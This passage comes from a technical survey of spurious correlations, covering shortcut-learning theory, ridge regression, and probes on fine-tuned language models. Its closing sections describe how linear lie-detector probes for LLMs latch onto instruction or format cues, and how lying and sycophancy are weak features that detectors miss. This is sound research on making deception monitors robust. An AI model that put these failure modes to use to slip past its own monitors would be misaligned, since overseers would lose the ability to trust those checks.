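They interpret the small overlap as a sign that the network has separated the two features. But two random selections of these sizes from a ResNet-50's 2,048 entries would share about 5 entries on Waterbirds and 3 on Dominoes. If the network kept the features in separate entries, we would expect less overlap than chance, but the observed overlap is slightly greater.

Deleting the shared entries lowered the core correlation on Waterbirds from 0.83 to 0.78 and barely changed it on Dominoes, so the features can be decoded from mostly different entries. Some entries may still encode both features, and Le and colleagues found entries in their skin-lesion network that responded to both lesions and patches.

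### What persists and what retraining changes

Learning the core feature can displace a spurious feature from a network's representation when the spurious correlation ρ is weak, but not when it is strong. In the parity experiments with 4 spurious and 10 core bits, a probe could still recover the spurious feature after long training when ρ was high, even with regularisation. At about ρ = 0.6, the spurious feature became less decodable as the network learned the core one, and the total weight on the spurious neurons fell.

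The spurious neurons remain, so last-layer retraining has to work by giving them less weight. Qiu and colleagues checked this by comparing the average final weights on the core and spurious neurons.

| Last layer | Parity: core weight | Parity: spurious weight | Staircase: core weight | Staircase: spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on correlated data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
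| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

On balanced data, the weight on the spurious neurons fell almost to zero. The two-margin loss predicts this, because at ρ = 0.5 the best spurious margin is zero for every core margin. The loss also explains why retraining helped most early in training. While the core margin is below the threshold, removing the spurious margin corrects every minority error, but later few errors remain.

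The formula helps explain why the first few balanced examples brought the largest improvement. Lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the limiting spurious margin by 0.83, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces it by only 0.20.

In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, retraining on data with the original correlation also made the network more robust. Hill and colleagues found no such benefit. The difference may be partly due to the heavy L1 penalty that Qiu and colleagues used.

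### When early mistakes do not identify the minority

Several methods for training without group labels depend on the order in which a network learns the two features. Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a first network briefly and takes the misclassified examples to be the minority. It then trains a second network on data in which those examples appear more often. This can work only if the first network learns the spurious feature before the core one.

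Parities satisfy this condition because a network learns the short parity long before the long one. Staircases often do not, because the network learns the first steps of both functions at the same time, so its early mistakes include many majority examples.

Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and the true minority by dividing the size of their intersection by the size of their union. The overlap stayed below 0.5 at every stopping point, both on a staircase task with 10 spurious and 14 core bits and on a harder Dominoes task, in which the core feature was cat or dog and the spurious feature was truck or car.

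They then compared the final core correlations on these two tasks.

| Training | Hard staircase, ρ = 0.9 | Hard Dominoes, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| On uncorrelated data | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| On correlated data | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Four methods that infer the minority | −0.31 to 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
| On correlated data, last layer retrained on balanced data | 0.62 | 0.55 |

All four inference methods did worse than ordinary training. Retraining the last layer helped, but it closed only about 30% of the gap to uncorrelated training on the staircase task and about 54% on Dominoes. Both tasks had limited data, and the staircase network trained on 60,000 examples. If the data run out before the network has fully learned the core feature, retraining the last layer cannot recover the part it didn't learn.

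*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPARE, one of the methods in these tests, which is based on a theory of early training. SPARE clusters the examples in each class by the network's output after one or two epochs, then samples small clusters more often. On the standard benchmarks Waterbirds and UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 91.6% and 76.9%, compared with 83.1% and 55.8% for Just Train Twice. It also uncovered a natural shortcut in a subset of ImageNet, where a network trained from random weights associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs.

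Their theory explains both the successes and the failures. It assumes that each input is the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector and noise. In the first steps of training, each vector's contribution to the output grows linearly with time. With balanced classes and one spurious feature per class, the spurious contribution grows faster under the same condition that initially put minority examples on the wrong side in the two-weight classifier. The lengths of the vectors take the place of the signal strengths in that condition. When it holds by a wide margin, majority and minority examples receive clearly different outputs within the first epochs, and clustering can separate them. It does not hold by a wide margin in Qiu and colleagues' harder tasks, because the spurious feature is not much easier to learn than the core one.

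### When the core feature stays suppressed

Yang and colleagues also prove a result that seems to conflict with the eventual success of Qiu and colleagues' networks. It depends on each feature's noise-to-signal ratio, the standard deviation of its noise divided by the length of its vector. If R_s and R_c are the ratios for the spurious and core features, then at a certain point in training the core feature's contribution to the output on majority examples is at most about

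√2 R_s / R_c,

where the target output is ±1. If the spurious feature is ten times less noisy than the core one, the core feature contributes at most 0.14. If the two are equally noisy, the bound is 1.41 and rules out nothing.

The proof builds on a 2020 result by Hu and colleagues that a wide two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model early in training. The bound holds at the point when that linear model converges and the network begins to learn non-linear functions. Yang and colleagues argue that the network continues to neglect the core feature after this point, because the spurious feature already brings the loss on most majority examples close to zero and the network later overfits the small minority. This account is plausible, but the theorem does not cover this later stage of training.

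Yang and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the minority becomes a vanishing fraction of the data as the training set grows. This removes the errors that, at a fixed ρ, would continue to push the network towards the core feature. Under squared error, the best output based on the spurious feature alone is 2ρ − 1 times that feature, which leaves an error of 2(1 − ρ) on majority examples and 2ρ on minority ones. The average is 4ρ(1 − ρ), compared with 1 before training. Qiu and colleagues derived the same factor for the logistic loss, and it goes to zero as ρ approaches 1.

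In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) followed a non-linear network through training without using the linear approximation. Each input is a list of d bits. The label is the XOR of two bits, and a third bit is the spurious feature. They trained both layers of a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, using new examples in every batch. Glasgow (2024) had already shown that when there is no spurious feature, such a network can learn XOR from only slightly more than d examples.

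In their main theorem, published in June 2026, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that this much data is no longer enough if the spurious correlation is sufficiently strong. After the network has trained for as long as it would need to learn XOR alone, its accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority ones as d grows. They call this correlation "maximally strong", but ρ is not exactly 1. The minority share has to shrink faster than 1/log d.

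The proof divides training into three stages:

1. In a very short first stage, each unit's weight on the spurious bit takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. The spurious weight then grows exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but they start further behind, and soon the spurious bit alone decides nearly every prediction.
3. For most of training, the spurious weight grows more slowly because majority examples already have large margins. Those margins also shrink the gradient for XOR, so its weights hardly grow at all.

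Only the third stage requires the extreme correlation. At a fixed ρ below 1, the spurious weight should stop growing when the network's average margin reaches log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), the same value as in Qiu and colleagues' spurious-only optimum. The gradient for XOR is then smaller but not zero.

In simulations with 100 input bits and ten hidden units, the network learned XOR when the minority was large enough. Several units with small spurious weights picked it up after about 500 steps. Other units kept the spurious feature, as in the parity experiments. In a run at ρ = 0.9, however, XOR remained suppressed throughout the period shown.

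LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this evidence as preliminary and supplement it with an idealised calculation for one unit. If the spurious weight is already at its equilibrium, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

2ρ(1 − ρ) log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, it overtakes the spurious weight at a training time (steps × learning rate) of about 18 for ρ = 0.9, 27 for ρ = 0.95 and 84 for ρ = 0.99. In this calculation a single unit switches from the spurious feature to XOR, whereas in the simulations different units learned the two features. The calculation may therefore describe how ρ affects the delay, but not how the network divides its units.

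| | Qiu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | LaBonte and Muthukumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | Parity or staircase of many bits | A direction in the input for each class | XOR of two bits |
| Spurious feature | A parity or staircase of fewer bits | A direction in the input | One bit |
| Loss | Logistic | Squared | Logistic |
| Training examples | New in every batch in the main experiments | A fixed set | New in every batch |
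| Minority share | Constant | Goes to zero as the training set grows | Goes to zero as the number of bits grows |
| Period covered by the theory | Separate stages, each with its own assumptions | Until the linear approximation converges | The time needed to learn XOR alone |
| Outcome for the core feature | The network learns it late | Contributes little to the output on majority examples | Does not affect most predictions |

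The outcomes are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the minority share. If the share stays constant, minority errors keep pushing the network towards the core feature, and the network can learn it with enough new data. If the share vanishes, the push vanishes too, at least for the period the theorems cover. Real datasets have a fixed ρ and a limited number of examples, so neither case describes them exactly.

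Both theorems are about the network's output, but their settings have different implications for a probe. In Yang and colleagues' model, the core feature is a direction in the input, and the hidden layer is wide and stays close to its random initial state, so a linear probe could probably recover the core feature even though the feature hardly affects the output.

XOR is different because the hidden layer has to compute it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, the spurious weight becomes so large that the spurious bit alone determines which units are active on nearly every input. A linear probe is then limited in the same way as in Shah and colleagues' network with one hidden layer, and is right at most about 75% of the time on balanced data. Here the spurious feature has kept the core feature from becoming linearly decodable, so retraining the last layer could not fix the classifier.

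## Overparameterisation as a form of regularisation

LaBonte and Muthukumar had to follow their network through training step by step because no formula gives its final weights. Linear regression has such a formula, and Bombari and Mondelli (2025) use it in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* to calculate how much a fitted model relies on a spurious feature. They then show that a model built on random features behaves like a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The number of parameters affects the strength of that penalty, and therefore how much the model relies on the spurious feature.

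### Ridge regression and a measure of reliance

A linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of the input coordinates. Ridge regression adds an L2 penalty, choosing the weights w that minimise

average squared error + λ‖w‖²,

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. A feature with a large variance needs only a small weight to move the output, so the penalty favours such features over others that predict the label equally well.

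In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, each input has a core part x_c and a spurious part x_s, both of which can have many coordinates. The label is θ·x_c plus noise. The spurious part is correlated with the core part, and therefore with the label, but it adds no information about the label once the core part is known, so the best possible regression would ignore it.

To measure what a fitted model has learned from the spurious part, C, they take an example, keep its spurious part and replace its core part with an independent one. C is the covariance between the model's output on this mixed input and the original example's label. The new core part is independent of that label, so any covariance must come from the spurious part. In a linear model with one spurious coordinate, C is the weight on that coordinate times the coordinate's covariance with the label.

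### A case with two coordinates

Let the core and spurious parts each have one coordinate, with variances 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1.8. Their covariance matrix is

Σ = [1, 1.8; 1.8, 4],

and their correlation coefficient is 1.8/√4 = 0.9. (Two balanced features with values ±1 have this correlation when ρ = 0.95.) Let the label equal the core coordinate. With unlimited data, the ridge weights are (Σ + λI)⁻¹ times the covariances of the two coordinates with the label, which are 1 and 1.8. This gives

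w_c = (0.76 + λ)/D and w_s = 1.8λ/D, with D = 0.76 + 5λ + λ².

| Penalty λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Without a penalty, the regression uses only the core feature. As λ grows, weight moves to the spurious feature, which can produce the same change in output with half the weight. C peaks at λ ≈ 0.87. Beyond that, the penalty shrinks both weights so far that C falls, although the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps rising. For comparison, a regression that used only the spurious coordinate, without a penalty, would have C = 0.81.

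The ordinary test error barely reflects this shift. At λ = 1, the core weight has fallen 74% from its original value, but the squared error on data with the same correlation is only 12% of the label's variance, because the spurious coordinate substitutes for the core one. If the two coordinates become independent while the label still follows the core one, the error rises to 83%.

At very large λ, the weights become proportional to each feature's covariance with the label, here in the ratio 1 to 1.8. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) derives the same limit for linear probes of language models, but in that setting the penalty protects against spurious features. An unpenalised probe can put a large weight on a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because it divides a small accidental covariance by an even smaller variance. If the covariance is 0.0005 and the variance is 0.0001, the weight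 is 5, and adding 0.01 to the divisor as a penalty cuts it to about 0.05. Ridge regression therefore suppresses spurious features with low variance but can promote those with high variance.

### Simplicity and correlation in many dimensions

With finite data, the weights depend on which examples happen to be in the training set. Theorem 1 shows that in high dimensions C is nevertheless close to a value that we can calculate from the covariance matrix. The calculation replaces λ with a larger number τ, which solves

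τ = λ + (τ/n) × the sum of e/(e + τ) over the eigenvalues e of Σ,

where n is the number of training examples. The eigenvalues are the variances of the data along its principal directions. The average weights are then (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ(θ, 0), which is the formula from the two-coordinate case with τ in place of λ.

If there are more examples than coordinates, τ is zero when λ is zero. If there are fewer, τ stays positive even without a penalty. Suppose the input consists of d independent copies of the pair above and there are d training examples, half as many as coordinates. At λ = 0 the equation gives τ = √0.76 ≈ 0.87, exactly where C is largest. The smallest weights that fit every training label therefore rely on the spurious part as much as any ridge solution to this problem does. (With ‖θ‖ = 1, C is again 0.48.)

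C depends on two properties of the data as well as on the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli measure the simplicity of the spurious part by the spectrum of its covariance matrix, Σ_ss. The largest eigenvalue, M, is the variance along the direction in which the spurious part varies most. The spurious part is simpler by this measure when M is larger.

They measure the correlation through the Schur complement of the full covariance matrix, which for the core part is

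S = Σ_cc − Σ_cs Σ_ss⁻¹ Σ_sc.

S is the variation left in the core part after the best linear prediction from the spurious part. In the two-coordinate case it is 1 − 1.8²/4 = 0.19, so the spurious coordinate explains 81% of the core coordinate's variance. With many coordinates, the smallest eigenvalue of S, m, is the variance left along the direction of the core part with the least variation left. When m is close to zero, the regression can replace the core part along that direction with the spurious part and fit the data almost as well.

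Putting these quantities into the formula for the weights gives a limit on C:

|C| ≤ ‖θ‖² ‖Σ_cc‖ × M/(M + τ) × τ/(m + τ),

where ‖Σ_cc‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the core covariance. C can be large only if τ is well above m, so that the penalty makes the substitution worthwhile, and not far above M, where it would suppress the spurious part as well. A simple, strongly correlated spurious feature has a large M and a small m, which leaves a wide range of penalties between them.

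In the two-coordinate case, C depends on both the spurious variance and the correlation. With λ = 1, a spurious variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.9, C is 0.48. Reducing only the variance, to 0.25, lowers C to 0.09. Reducing only the correlation, to 0.5, lowers C to 0.11.

### The cost of choosing the penalty by test loss

Choosing the penalty that gives the lowest error on held-out data may not avoid the problem, because such data usually have the same correlation as the training set. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the λ with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in an interval where C is increasing. Lowering the penalty slightly from that value would reduce the reliance on the spurious feature but raise the test loss.

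The reason is that a penalty also reduces the influence of label noise. An example is the two-coordinate case with 20 training examples and label noise of variance 1, ignoring the difference between the sample and true covariances. Without a penalty, the expected test loss exceeds the unavoidable noise by 0.100, and C is zero on average. The excess is smallest, at 0.085, when λ is about 0.065, which gives a C of 0.19. This penalty lowers the total test loss by less than 2% but raises C to two-fifths of its maximum.

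### From the number of parameters to a penalty

Random-features models, such as those Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds, multiply the input by a fixed random matrix, apply a non-linear function, and train only the weights on the p resulting features. Bombari and Mondelli show that, with squared loss, such a model has the same C as a linear regression on the original input with a different ridge penalty.

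Part of this penalty comes from the non-linear function itself. In high dimensions, we can approximate each random feature as a linear function of the input plus a remainder that behaves like independent noise on each example. Let μ₁² be the variance of the linear part and μ₊² that of the remainder. If the model adds Λ times the squared length of its weights to the total squared error, the equivalent penalty for a large p is approximately

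λ_eff = (T/n) × (μ₊² + Λ/p)/μ₁²,

where T is the total variance of the input. The remainder has the same effect as a penalty because the model can use it to fit what is left of each training label, with little effect on new examples. As p grows, λ_eff falls towards a floor, which is positive for any non-linear function. At Λ = 0 it is at the floor already, and adding parameters no longer changes it.

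The ratio μ₊²/μ₁² sets the floor. With the constant part left out, it is about 0.36 for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It is about 0.07 for tanh, which is smoother. We can apply this to the d copies of the pair, now with 4d training examples and no explicit penalty.

| Model | Equivalent penalty λ_eff | τ | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very wide model with tanh features | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
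| Very wide model with ReLU features | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Linear regression has twice as many examples as weights here and does not use the spurious part. The random-features models can fit every training label, including the noisy ones, and they rely on the spurious part even though training includes no explicit penalty on large weights. In this sense, overparameterisation acts as regularisation and causes the reliance.

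If a model is already overparameterised and Λ is fixed above zero, adding parameters instead lowers λ_eff. In the range of penalties where C increases with λ, which includes the penalty with the lowest test loss, this reduces reliance on the spurious feature until λ_eff reaches its floor. If the penalty were so strong that C had passed its peak, adding parameters would first increase C.

An earlier result covers smaller models too. Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models*, compared random features with the kernel method that they approximate, which corresponds to infinitely many features. They proved that a model with P features and ridge λ behaves on average like the kernel method with a larger ridge λ̃, where

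λ̃ = λ + (λ̃/P) × the sum of dᵢ/(λ̃ + dᵢ),

and the dᵢ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the training data. This has the same form as the equation for τ, with the number of features in place of the number of examples. If every dᵢ is 1 and λ is 0.1, then λ̃ is 1.18 with half as many features as examples, 0.37 with equal numbers, 0.17 with twice as many and 0.11 with ten times as many. So a small model is the more heavily regularised one.

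Jacot and colleagues scale each feature by 1/√P, so λ̃ approaches the chosen λ instead of zero. Their result also confirms that, without a penalty, the average prediction equals that of the unpenalised kernel method once there are at least as many features as examples. A single model can still be far from this average when the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal, because its predictions then vary greatly with the random features drawn. With 100 MNIST images, the test error of the averaged models agreed almost perfectly with that of the kernel method at ridge λ̃.

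Bombari and Mondelli report that experiments on Gaussian data, Color-MNIST and CIFAR-10 support their theory. The image experiments matter because real images do not follow the Gaussian distribution that such calculations often assume. However, they still test regression models, and C is a covariance, so a value of C does not translate directly into a worst-group accuracy.

### How this relates to memorising minority examples

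Sagawa and colleagues explained the harm from size by the number of examples that a max-margin classifier has to memorise. Their simplified model, with its nearly perpendicular noise coordinates, turns into ridge regression if we replace the margin conditions with squared loss. Fitting example i exactly then adds rᵢ²/σ² to the squared length of the weights, where the residual rᵢ is the part of the label that the core and spurious coordinates leave unexplained and σ² is again the squared length of a noise vector. The smallest weights that fit every label therefore minimise

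the sum of rᵢ² + σ²(w_core² + w_spu²),

which is a ridge regression on the two features. Memorisation and regularisation are then two descriptions of one calculation. The max-margin version differs in that it charges only for examples that fall short of their margin, while squared loss also charges for those that exceed it.

The calculation also shows why model size mattered so much under reweighting. Suppose the core coordinate equals the label plus noise of variance 1, the spurious coordinate has no noise, and ρ = 0.9. With many training examples, the penalty σ² is negligible, and the fits are as follows.

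| Squared-loss fit | Core weight | Spurious weight | Error on minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise coordinates, reweighted | 0.50 | 0 | 16% |
| No noise coordinates, not reweighted | 0.26 | 0.59 | 89% |
| Very many noise coordinates, reweighted or not | 0.26 | 0.59 | 89% |

A model that fits every label exactly has no errors left to reweight, so the large model reaches the same solution with or without group weights. Without reweighting, model size makes no difference in this example. This matches Sagawa and colleagues' finding that worst-group error under ERM was poor at every model size.

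The spurious weight in this table comes from noise in the core coordinate, not from a penalty. Because of that noise, the spurious coordinate carries extra information about the label, and even an unpenalised regression uses it. In Bombari and Mondelli's data, the spurious part carries no extra information, so on average a regression uses it only if there is an explicit or implicit penalty. Real datasets may combine both causes. If the spurious feature is merely easier to use, weaker regularisation should reduce the reliance on it, but if the core feature is noisy, removing the penalty leaves much of that reliance in place.

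In both accounts, a preference for small weights among the many that fit the training data can favour the spurious feature, and a stronger correlation makes this worse. The accounts differ on what happens as a model grows. Under reweighting, the memorisation argument predicts more reliance on the spurious feature, because the group weights lose their effect. For unweighted squared loss, the regularisation argument usually predicts less reliance if the penalty is fixed, and no change once the model is very wide if there is no penalty.

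The two accounts also differ on the effect of the penalty. Strong L2 penalties improved worst-group error in Sagawa and colleagues' large models, whereas in Bombari and Mondelli's regression a stronger penalty raises C over much of its range. The results are compatible because the penalties in the large models helped by restoring the effect of reweighting, which the regression does not use. The flat ERM results on Waterbirds fit both accounts, so they do not favour either. Varying p at a fixed positive penalty, with and without reweighting on the same data, would test the predictions where they differ.

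Neither theory describes a network that learns its representation. In Bombari and Mondelli's linear regression, the core part is in the input at every λ, so a linear probe fitted to data in which the core and spurious parts are independent could recover it even where C is largest. In the random-features models, the representation is fixed before training. More features may make the core part easier to decode, but the training labels cannot enhance or suppress it. Both theories therefore explain how size changes the final weights, but not how it changes the decodability of the core feature when the earlier layers are also trained.

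## Fine-tuned language models and their probes

A pretrained language model represents many properties of a text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on correlated data can change those representations as well as the final weights, so theories that assume fixed features do not cover it. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues found that such training made the core feature easier to decode from BERT, which has a few hundred million parameters. Experiments from 2026 test models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

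### Planted cues in two small models

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on three tasks with spurious cues. Two use SST-2, a collection of sentences with positive or negative sentiment. In one, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences begin with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".

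The third task uses MultiNLI, reduced to deciding whether the first sentence entails the second. The cue is the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first. Models trained on the unaltered dataset also use this cue. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that removing the overlap lowered the probability that BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, assigned to entailment by about 15 percentage points on average. Some of that drop may be legitimate, because shared words can be real evidence of entailment.

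For the overlap task, Singh set ρ directly by sampling the training pairs. For the sentiment tasks, Singh varied the share of training sentences that received the cue and left the rest unaltered. With no cue in the training data, accuracy on unaltered sentences was 93.2% for Llama and 91.8% for Gemma. The table gives the results when 99% of training examples followed the cue. Its last column covers the probes, discussed below.

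| Cue | Model | Accuracy when the cue is no help | Points lost relative to tests with the cue | Cosine between probes, deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 49.0% | 51 | about 0.26–0.28 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 60.2% | 39 | about 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | about 70% | 30 | about 0.09–0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 84.2% | 15 | about 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 81.1% | 15 | about 0.10–0.15 |
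| Word overlap | Gemma | 82.3% | 11 | about 0.06–0.11 |

SST-2 is usually distributed in lower case. If Singh used that version, a classifier that relied only on capitals would call every unaltered sentence positive and be right about half the time, which is roughly Llama's score. Llama's gap rose from 14.4 points when 90% of sentences had the cue to 17.8 points at 95% and 51 points at 99%.

The overlap results look milder partly because they average over easy cases, where overlap agrees with the label, and hard cases, where it doesn't. Llama scored 95.75% when overlap agreed with the label. If it did equally well on the easy half of the balanced test set, it must have scored about 66% on the hard half. The same calculation gives about 71% for Gemma.

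### Whether the label stayed decodable

At every tenth of training, Singh fitted two linear probes to each layer, one for the label and one for the cue. Singh reports the angle between the two probes' weights but not the label probe's accuracy, so it remains unclear whether sentiment was still decodable when Llama's accuracy fell to 49.0%. The only decodability result is for the speaker prefix, which the probes recovered perfectly or almost perfectly.

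The classifier's last layer is a linear readout of the representation, so for word overlap the label must be decodable from that representation with at least 81% accuracy. The 49.0% score for capitals gives no such lower limit.

Singh's measure is the absolute cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. Singh argues that a cue does harm when this similarity is high, and that a decodable cue can be harmless when the similarity is low.

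The opening example shows that a classifier can fail on minority examples even when the cosine between the probes is low. Probes fitted to balanced data on the representation (3a, y) have weights along (0, 1) for the bird and (1, 0) for the background, so their cosine is 0, but the classifier with weights (1, 1) gets every minority example wrong. The cosine also depends on the probes' training data. After one step of training at ρ = 0.95, the two probes point along (2.7, 1) and (3, 0.9), and their cosine is 0.998, although the representation has not changed.

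In Singh's results, the cosine is clearly higher for capitals than for the speaker prefix or word overlap. It does not clearly differ between those two, even though the prefix reduced Llama's accuracy twice as much as word overlap did.

Singh also added a penalty that discourages alignment between the label and the cue in the last layer. In runs with 10,000 training examples at 99% prevalence, the penalty raised accuracy for capitals and word overlap but not for the speaker prefix. All four gains, on two tasks and two models, were exactly 10.0 points, which is unlikely to occur by chance. The paper also labels its plots of additional random seeds "illustrative", so the size of the benefit needs independent confirmation.

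The same runs exposed a weakness of Just Train Twice, which treats the examples a first network misclassifies as the minority group. On the capitals task, the first Llama model misclassified only 7 of its 10,000 training sentences, so the method identified almost no minority examples for its second stage.

### Training data in which two features always agree

If all the code in a training set contains Spanish text and all the prose is in English, a classifier that separates the two classes could be using either the language or the presence of code. Only testing it on Spanish prose and English code can show which. An informal set of experiments in 2026 used this kind of test to compare 37 features of text, including language, capital letters, hedging, sycophancy and lying. Language models wrote the passages, and both classes drew on the same topics.

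The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. Each pair can correlate in two ways (for example, Spanish with code or Spanish with prose), which makes 1,326 contests. ρ was 1 in every contest. The experimenters fine-tuned all of Qwen3-1.7B to answer X or Y, and separately fitted a linear probe to the original model's activations, averaged over the passage.

They summarised the results with a rating for each feature, similar to the ratings of chess players. Let D be the average log-odds with which a classifier sides with feature A over feature B on the two held-out combinations. The model is

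D ≈ s_A − s_B,

where s is a feature's strength. If language had a strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, for example, the predicted log-odds would be 5, or odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of language. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

A short calculation shows why this works for probes. Suppose the average activation of a passage is a fixed baseline, plus or minus u/2 for language and plus or minus v/2 for code. The two training classes then differ by u + v, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly in that direction. Its score for Spanish prose, measured from the midpoint between the classes, is

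½(u − v)·(u + v) = ½(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²).

The terms that mix u and v cancel, so the margin is the difference between two numbers, one for each feature. The probe classifies by whichever feature changes the activations more.

A probe fitted to these perfectly correlated data therefore defaults to the stronger feature, as the one in the opening example does at ρ = 1. Its failure to detect the weaker feature does not show that the feature is absent.

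Adding examples where the features disagree, labelled according to the weaker one, can break the tie between them. For both fine-tuning and probes, the experimenters found that the number of such examples mattered, not their share of the data. Marty and colleagues' description-length formula is broadly consistent with this, since it gives similar minority counts for training sets of very different sizes. Singh's figures fit less well. If the first set of runs used 2,000 sentences, as Singh's probing runs on SST-2 did, then 95% prevalence left 100 sentences unaltered, the same number as 99% prevalence in the runs with 10,000. Yet Llama's gap was 17.8 points at 95% and 30.2 at 99%. The larger runs also had more training steps, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the share.

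In another test, the training data covered three of the four combinations, labelled by the weaker feature. Classifiers labelled the fourth combination correctly for 69% of feature pairs. A classifier can fail despite perfect training accuracy because two rules fit the three combinations. For example, if code is the weaker feature and the training data contains Spanish code, Spanish prose and English prose, the label could depend on code alone or on code and Spanish together. Only English code distinguishes the two rules. The failures occurred mainly when the features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7, and mostly involved features such as lying.

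### What makes a feature strong

For probes, the size of the mean activation difference between a feature's two values predicted the feature's strength well, as the calculation suggests. It predicted strength less well for fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Measuring the difference at the position where the model is about to answer raised the correlation to 0.85. Fine-tuning was particularly sensitive to small inserted marks, such as a random string that occurs once in a passage. Such a mark hardly changes the average activation, but a fine-tuned network can learn to detect it.

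Like availability, strength therefore depends on the network that extracts the feature, but here it also depends on the training method. The same model trained on the same texts can default to different features under different training methods.

An instruction that named the intended feature usually moved the fine-tuned classifier towards it, including in most cases where that feature had been losing. The same instruction barely moved the probe, even though it came before the passage so that it could influence the activations. Making the losing feature more pronounced, for example by turning every sentence into an obvious lie, moved fine-tuning by about 3.7 in log-odds and the probe by only 0.22.

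Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features for both methods, and probes ranked them near the bottom at every depth of the network. A detector for lies could therefore learn almost any other property that happens to distinguish the lies in its training data. With Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmful advice most of all, and naming the intended feature worked even for lying. The features became stronger under probes too, but by less.

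The order of strengths for probes hardly depended on the model. Its rank correlations with the orders for four other models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, were 0.98 to 0.99. The corresponding correlations for fine-tuning were 0.82 to 0.92.

These results need more caution than their precision suggests. AI systems did most of the experimental work under human direction, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The experimenters are about 80% confident that the overall account is right, but think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. They worry most about the generated text. Fine-tuning was also unstable when the features were evenly matched, and about 40% of those runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label.

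### Lie detectors that learned something else

Probes built for practical use can fail in the same way. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes that earlier work had proposed for detecting lies or deception, using three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model factual questions twice, once as a normal assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would say.

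Most probes separated the true answers from the false ones. But each true answer came with the assistant's instructions and each false one with the role's, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instructions. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the role's instructions. In a further test, they reversed the usual relation between truth and obedience. The model had to answer in square brackets, but the correct answer broke this rule and the wrong one followed it.

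The table gives the AUC of three probes for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false answer ranks above every true one.

| Training data for the probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Correct answer breaks the format rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
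| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The second probe did not fail the format test because truth was missing from the activations. The third has the same linear form and reads the same model, and it separated the answers perfectly. Its additional questions break the correlation between truth and obedience, because the obedient answer is the false one. (It also covers a third topic, so the extra questions may not account for all of the improvement.)

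Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove exactly the confusion that this test measures, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks, and the role-playing results are more independent evidence. Other spurious features probably remain, since on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the format test and two similar ones but scored 0.171 on the role-playing answers with shared instructions.

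Another approach keeps the training data unchanged and restricts which parts of the activations the probe can use. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) applies PCA to activations from one set of data and searches for the components on which a probe transfers best to another. With 8 to 15 well-chosen components, a probe fitted to the first set nearly matched one fitted to the second. The search uses labels from the second set, so it doesn't provide a detector for unfamiliar data. But it shows that the first set contained enough information to fit a probe that transfers, and that including the other components made the probe transfer worse.

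### Tests across model sizes

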